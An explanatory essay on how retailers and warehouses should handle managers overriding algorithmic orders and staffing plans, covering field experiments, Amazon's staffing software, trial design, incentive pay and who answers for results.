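Under a duty to report, the manager enters what she knows into the program, which calculates the order. The accuracy of the result depends heavily on what she is asked. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking people for a forecast with asking them how far the algorithm should adjust its own forecast for information it lacks. They showed that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people are inconsistent in how they use information the algorithm already has.

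A manager who forecasts Saturday's total demand has to estimate ordinary demand, which the program already does, before she adds the effect of the fête. Suppose the random error in her estimate of ordinary Saturday demand has a standard deviation of 12 punnets, and the error in her estimate of the fête's effect has one of 5. If the two errors are unrelated, the error in her total has a standard deviation of √(12² + 5²) = 13 punnets. If the program estimates ordinary demand well and she estimates only the fête's effect, the error she contributes has a standard deviation of 5 punnets.

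*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* studies another way to use what people know, in which a person sets limits in advance, such as 40 to 120 punnets, and the algorithm sets the order within them. In the paper's model, such limits usually add nothing when the algorithm has plenty of data and a sound model. They can help when the model is wrong, the data are contaminated or the algorithm lacks information about the market. For a supermarket, they would catch an absurd order after a till fault but do little for the fête, because 60 and 90 punnets are both within the limits.

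### Free, banned and capped overrides in vending machines

Zhao and colleagues tested three of these rules at a large Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 4,000 SKUs. They randomly assigned 553 workers to no overrides, unrestricted overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine in each restocking decision. A downward override cuts the quantity the AI system chose for a product.

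| Rule | Inventory compared with no overrides | Sales compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two cuts per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Forecasts were usually more accurate after planners lowered them, but unrestricted overrides reduced sales in the vending experiment. One possible reason is that accuracy studies often compare forecasts with recorded sales rather than demand, so a cut that causes a stockout can look accurate. The vending experiment compared sales between randomly assigned groups, so a cut that emptied a slot lowered the sales of the group that made it.

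The free group's result is clearly bad. Suppose a machine holds stock that cost £500, sells £12,000 of goods a year and keeps 40% of that as profit before other costs, and that holding stock costs 25% of its value a year. Reducing inventory by 1.95% then saves about £2.40 a year, while losing 1.19% of sales costs about £57.

With the same figures, the cap saves only £1.60 a year compared with a ban. A 0.03% fall in sales would cancel that saving, and a trial with 553 workers could hardly detect so small a fall. The cap is still much better than free overrides, but its advantage over a ban depends on what else the lower stock saves. If the 1.28% of stock it removes would otherwise have spoiled every week, the saving is over £300 a year, but for products that keep, such as tins of cola, it is close to nothing.

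The experiment also didn't test a limit on increases. A grocer whose managers over-order for fear of empty shelves would need such a limit, but there is no direct evidence yet on how well it works.

### Why a cap can improve the overrides that remain

Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to selective filtering. Workers limited to two cuts had to decide which products to use them on, and they chose better products than workers with no limit did.

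Suppose a worker wants to cut five products in one machine. Two of the cuts would gain £3 and £2, and the other three would lose £1, £2 and £4. Making all five loses £2. If a cap limits her to two cuts and she can tell which are best, she gains £5. If she picks two at random, she loses 80p on average, and if she is surest about the worst two, she loses £6. A cap therefore helps most when people are most confident in their best ideas.

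The published averages support this explanation. If the cap had blocked cuts at random, the effects on inventory and sales would have shrunk in roughly the same proportion. The capped workers achieved 1.28 / 1.95 = 66% of the free group's reduction in inventory, so their sales would have fallen by about 0.78% (66% of the free group's 1.19%), which did not happen.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with local average treatment effects, which use random assignment to estimate how overrides affected sales of the products that workers changed because of the rule they were under. Suppose free overrides led workers to cut 10% of products and average sales fell by 1.19%. The loss on each product they cut would be 1.19 / 0.10, or about 12%. If capped workers cut 5% of products and average sales didn't move, the loss on each would be zero. The calculation assumes that the rule affects sales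 only through the overrides, so it would be misleading if workers who resented the ban also loaded the machines carelessly.

The gains were largest for experienced workers, high-incentive SKUs and products in the growth stage. Experienced workers may know more about their machines. High-incentive SKUs are presumably those that most affect a worker's pay, so she has a reason to think harder about them. The result for growth-stage products matches the one for new car parts, which also have a short sales history.

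These differences suggest giving different workers different override rights, and Zhao and colleagues simulated a personalised policy. In the simulation, it raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. No worker operated under that policy, so the figure is a prediction from the experiment's data. It also measures the chance that a product sells, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.19% fall in sales.

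Simulated policies tend to look better than they are, because the rule that looks best for each group does so partly by chance. Suppose two rules work equally well for everyone, and each group's measured result has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Choosing the better-looking rule for each group then produces an apparent gain of 2 / √π, or about 1.1 points, on average. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the rules with one part of the data and testing them on another. Even then, they would need a second experiment to find out whether workers behave differently once they learn that a colleague has five overrides and they have one.

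Co-author Han lists the paper as under review, and it covers only one company. Still, randomised comparisons of override rules in ordinary business are rare, and a cap costs almost nothing to try.

### How much control people need before they accept a program

A retailer may also allow overrides to persuade managers to use the program at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' test scores and could use either their own forecasts or a model's. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could change 10 of its 20 forecasts or move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

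In the second experiment, the researchers varied the size of the permitted change. About 70% of participants chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten, five or two percentiles, compared with just under half of those who could change nothing. People seemed to want some control but to care little about the amount. Those who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts overall, because their changes were small and the model forecast better than they did.

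The experiments give retailers a reason to limit overrides tightly. If the purpose of allowing overrides is to get managers to accept the model, letting them change each order by one case may achieve nearly as much as letting them rewrite it, and does far less harm when they are wrong. But unlike most store managers, participants could refuse to use the model at all. Managers who have to use a model they dislike may resist in other ways, such as hiding stock or recording a false delivery problem, which the experiments didn't measure.

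Kawaguchi (2021), *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, reports a field experiment in a beverage vending-machine business. An algorithm advised workers on which drinks to stock, and the experiment examined what happened when it took their own sales forecasts into account. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* cites this study alongside Dietvorst and colleagues' as evidence that additional control reduces aversion to algorithms. This form of control resembles a duty to report, since workers influence the recommendation before they receive it. It may suit a retailer better than a small override right, because it can increase workers' acceptance of the algorithm and also collect what they know.

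Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that letting people adjust automated recommendations increased use of the recommendations but reduced their accuracy. Whether allowing adjustments is worthwhile depends on how many managers would use the program without them. Suppose a program saves a store £100 a week when managers follow it, and small adjustments waste £10 of that. If allowing adjustments raises the share of managers who use the program from 50% to 75%, the average saving rises from £50 to £67.50. If 95% would have used it anyway, allowing adjustments lowers the average saving from £95 to at most £90.

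### Changing the program to fit the workers

Another way to reduce overrides is to find out when people make them and change the recommendation before they do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where workers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by switching to a larger box, and the departures slowed them down.

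Sun and colleagues identified two reasons why workers overrode the algorithm's choice of box. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked, such as that an item was soft and would fold. In other cases the algorithm's solution was possible but too fiddly to carry out, because every item had to be in exactly the right place. They trained a program to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then had the algorithm recommend a larger box for those packages from the start.

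The experiment randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and packing time by 4.5%. Workers saved the time they would have spent trying the small box.

Building managers' predictable overrides into the program makes sense when they reflect a cost the program leaves out, as with the supermarket managers' habit of moving orders to quiet days. A retailer should first check that the changes save time or money. If a manager always adds a case of salad before an audit and the program is updated to do the same, she will stop overriding it, but the shop will still throw salad away.

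### Amazon's warehouse managers

Amazon's warehouses show how a company may react when managers keep overriding its software. In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents and Slack messages about systems that recommend how many people should work in each area. *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS based on earlier Business Insider reporting, says one of these systems, Full Facility Load Balancing, recalculates its recommendations about every three minutes. According to the article, Amazon's own analysis put the potential savings at $193 million and nearly seven million hours of work a year.

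Managers overrode the software's recommendations, asked engineers to switch off automatic controls and found ways round them. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports their complaint that the software took people away after a brief dip in parcels, even though the work might return minutes later. They also objected that it moved workers out of critical areas and left others idle while different systems synchronised. One manager said its decisions sent parcels round the building several times before anyone processed them.

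Some of these complaints concern private information, and some describe faults that an engineer could fix, but one is harder to classify. A manager asked whether the software took into account that Henry, a big man, was much better at chasing parcels than Henrietta, who was 67, short and very light. He may have watched them both work, or he may have guessed from her age, sex and size. An override record would not show which, and a staffing decision based on the guess could be unlawful discrimination. Records of how fast each of them works would be a better basis for the decision than his opinion or software that leaves out individual speed.

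Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect productivity there, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a detailed Chinese account. Amazon's documents described problems with overstaffing, hours that managers concealed by editing time records, and loopholes in the rules. An area manager who answers only for her own area has reason to keep a spare worker even when another area needs him more.

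Amazon's planning documents argued that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. They called for tighter limits on how far managers could depart from the software, and listed fewer manual interventions as a measure of success. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports that the documents called the 2026 goal "hard enforcement".

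That shows that Amazon intended to make compliance mandatory, and it had at least begun to test enforcement. newmoney's *Amazon* also reports that soon after an early trial started, one manager asked for enforcement to be switched off, and within minutes a product manager agreed to do so for the time being. But there is no public confirmation that Amazon has made compliance mandatory across its warehouses. Its spokesperson disputed the story's premise and said that the technology was in a pilot at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the documents came from an early stage. The Chinese, Spanish, Greek and English-language accounts all rely on Business Insider, so they add no independent evidence. An engineer's biography on AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* page describes progress towards "hands-off-the-wheel" labour planning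 at more than 100 sort centres, but it isn't evidence of mandatory compliance because it doesn't set out what managers may change.

The number of manual interventions is a poor measure of success for either side, because enforcing the software's decisions reduces it to zero whether the software is right or wrong. To find out whether its managers are obstructing a good system or correcting a bad one, Amazon has to compare what happens to parcels and hours with and without their changes.

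### What a firm can't learn from one rule

According to one Amazon document, the company couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers were required to follow it. That is partly right. Amazon can compare a forecast of parcels with the number that arrive, whatever the managers do. But if a manager replaces a staffing plan before the shift, Amazon can't see how the original plan would have worked.

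If managers never change the software's plan, the company learns how the software performs but not what its managers know or how much better their changes would have been. It also can't see how the algorithm would have done if managers always override it.

More experience may not solve the problem. De Véricourt and Gurkan's paper *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, cited in the vision statement *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, models someone who supervises a machine over many decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts. A doctor who decides against a biopsy gets no laboratory result. Under some conditions, the supervisor never works out whether the machine is better than she is, and never stops overruling it occasionally. She can also become wrongly convinced that the machine is better.

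Strawberries pose a similar problem, because a manager who always cuts the order and sells out never learns whether the punnets they cut would have sold.

The solution is to choose at random between the manager's forecast and the program's, so that the manager's isn't used on all the fête days and the program's on all the quiet ones.

### A trial of override rights

Such a trial needs two kinds of random assignment, because a rule affects both which changes managers propose and whether those changes take effect. A retailer could run it for six months in this way:

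1. Randomly assign stores to four rules: no overrides, free overrides, at most two changes per delivery, or a duty to report.
2. In every store, save the program's order, the manager's preferred order and her reason before the goods arrive.
3. In stores with free or capped overrides, ignore a random tenth of the permitted changes and send the program's order.
4. In the stores without override rights, carry out a random tenth of the changes that managers say they would have made.
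5. Compare profit after waste, holding costs and wages, including any sales that moved to another product or day.

The fourth step makes a small exception to the ban, but without it the retailer couldn't learn what managers in those stores know, and managers would have less reason to answer seriously. Order changes due to broken coolers and corrections to staff availability should always be allowed, and the retailer should pay any premium the law requires for late schedule changes.

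Suppose managers with free overrides propose 10,000 changes. The retailer makes 9,000 of them and earns an average profit of £20.40 per product affected. It ignores the other 1,000 and earns an average of £20.00. Overrides therefore add 40p each, and measuring this cost the retailer £400 in profit on the changes it ignored. The managers' reasons for the changes may be more useful than the average. If a fifth of the changes cite a named event and gain £3 each, while the rest lose 25p each, the average is still 40p, but allowing only the changes that cite an event would raise the gain to 60p per proposal.

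Comparing whole stores under different rules can show how the rules affect managers' behaviour. Managers allowed two changes may choose them more carefully, and managers allowed none may stop talking to the council about roadworks. The random tenths can't show these effects, because they compare orders within stores that share a rule.

For a smaller number of orders, the retailer could also ask for the manager's figure before showing her the program's, to learn what she would have ordered alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) similarly distinguishes how far people comply with a recommendation from what they would choose without one. If one manager would have ordered 88 punnets and another 40, they may have very different knowledge even though both accept the program's order of 90.

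Small chains will struggle with the comparison between stores. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, at the 5% significance level, is

stores needed in each group ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / *d*)²

If the change in a store's sales over six months has a standard deviation of 5%, detecting a difference of 1% takes about 390 stores under each rule. Detecting the 1.19% loss that Zhao and colleagues reported would take about 280. A chain with 40 shops could instead randomise by product within each shop, which gives many more comparisons, but the rule for one product can then affect orders for another. For example, a manager who can't raise the strawberry order might order more raspberries.

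### Paying managers to look

A trial measures what managers know under the current arrangements, which partly determine what they find out. For example, a manager who can't change the order has little reason to phone and check the date of a local fête.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model a firm that chooses whether a person or an AI makes the final decision. The AI's choices fit the firm's interests better, but the person can discover useful information if she makes the effort, and she makes more effort when the decision is hers. When the firm needs that effort, it has a reason to give her authority even if she sometimes uses it for her own ends. In the model, the firm may also invest less in making the AI reliable, because she will work less hard if she expects the AI to get the answer right without her.

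This weakens the case for a duty to report. If managers never see their reports change an order, they will stop sending good reports. The program could show the manager that her note about the fête added 24 punnets to the order, and later how many sold. This would take little effort and give her some of the influence she would have had with the authority to override.

Pay is the other way to get people to look, and it becomes awkward as software improves. Bastani and Cachon's working paper on contracts between firms and people who work with AI has the title *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). A standard calculation from the economics of incentives shows how a paradox can arise. Suppose checking an order takes £1 of effort and always catches a bad mistake, and the program makes one in a share *q* of orders. The firm can't see whether the manager checked, so it pays her a fee for each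 order unless a mistake gets through. If she skips the check, she loses the fee only with probability *q*. She will therefore check only if

fee ≥ £1 / *q*

Supervision becomes ten times as expensive when the program's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The minimum fee rises from £10 to £100 per order, because a manager who never checks the program's work will almost never be caught.

The firm could instead pay for each mistake she catches. She would need £100 per catch at the lower error rate, but catches would be rare enough to keep the average cost at £1 per order. The firm would have to tell real catches from needless overrides, and managers would have a strong motive to claim false catches. Holding back a random tenth of changes would help by showing whether a manager's overrides are usually worthwhile.

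Checks also stop being worth their cost once errors are rare enough. If a bad mistake costs £50, a check is worth £5 on average when the error rate is 10%, but only 50p when it is 1%. A retailer whose software has reached the lower rate should ask managers to watch for particular events instead of reviewing every order.

### Who answers for the order

A retailer that limits override rights also has to change what it holds managers responsible for. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decisions as active involvement that includes the ability to intervene. Its list of mistaken assumptions about oversight includes the beliefs that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. A store manager whose name is on an order she couldn't change had neither the authority to decide nor the means to override.

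*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, argues that nominal oversight can itself do harm. Most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Requiring them to try creates a false sense of security and makes the vendors and policymakers behind the algorithm less accountable for the harm it does. Green writes about governments, where a wrong decision may deprive somebody of a benefit or their liberty, but a retailer can shift blame in the same way. If head office bans overrides and still penalises the store manager for spoiled fruit, the people who could fix the program have no reason to do so.

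Responsibility for results should depend on the override rule. Under a ban, head office is responsible for the order, and the store manager for storing and displaying the goods. Under a cap of two changes, the store manager is responsible for the two she made, but not for a third product she wasn't allowed to change. If a regional manager refuses a large change, he or she is responsible for the result. Under a duty to report, the store manager is responsible for passing on what she knew in time, and whoever runs the program is responsible for how it used the information.

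Performance pay has to reflect who made the decision. Suppose the program orders 200 bags of salad, the manager reports that the road will be closed, and the program doesn't change the order. If 80 bags go off, head office should pay for them, and the manager's waste bonus should be calculated without them.
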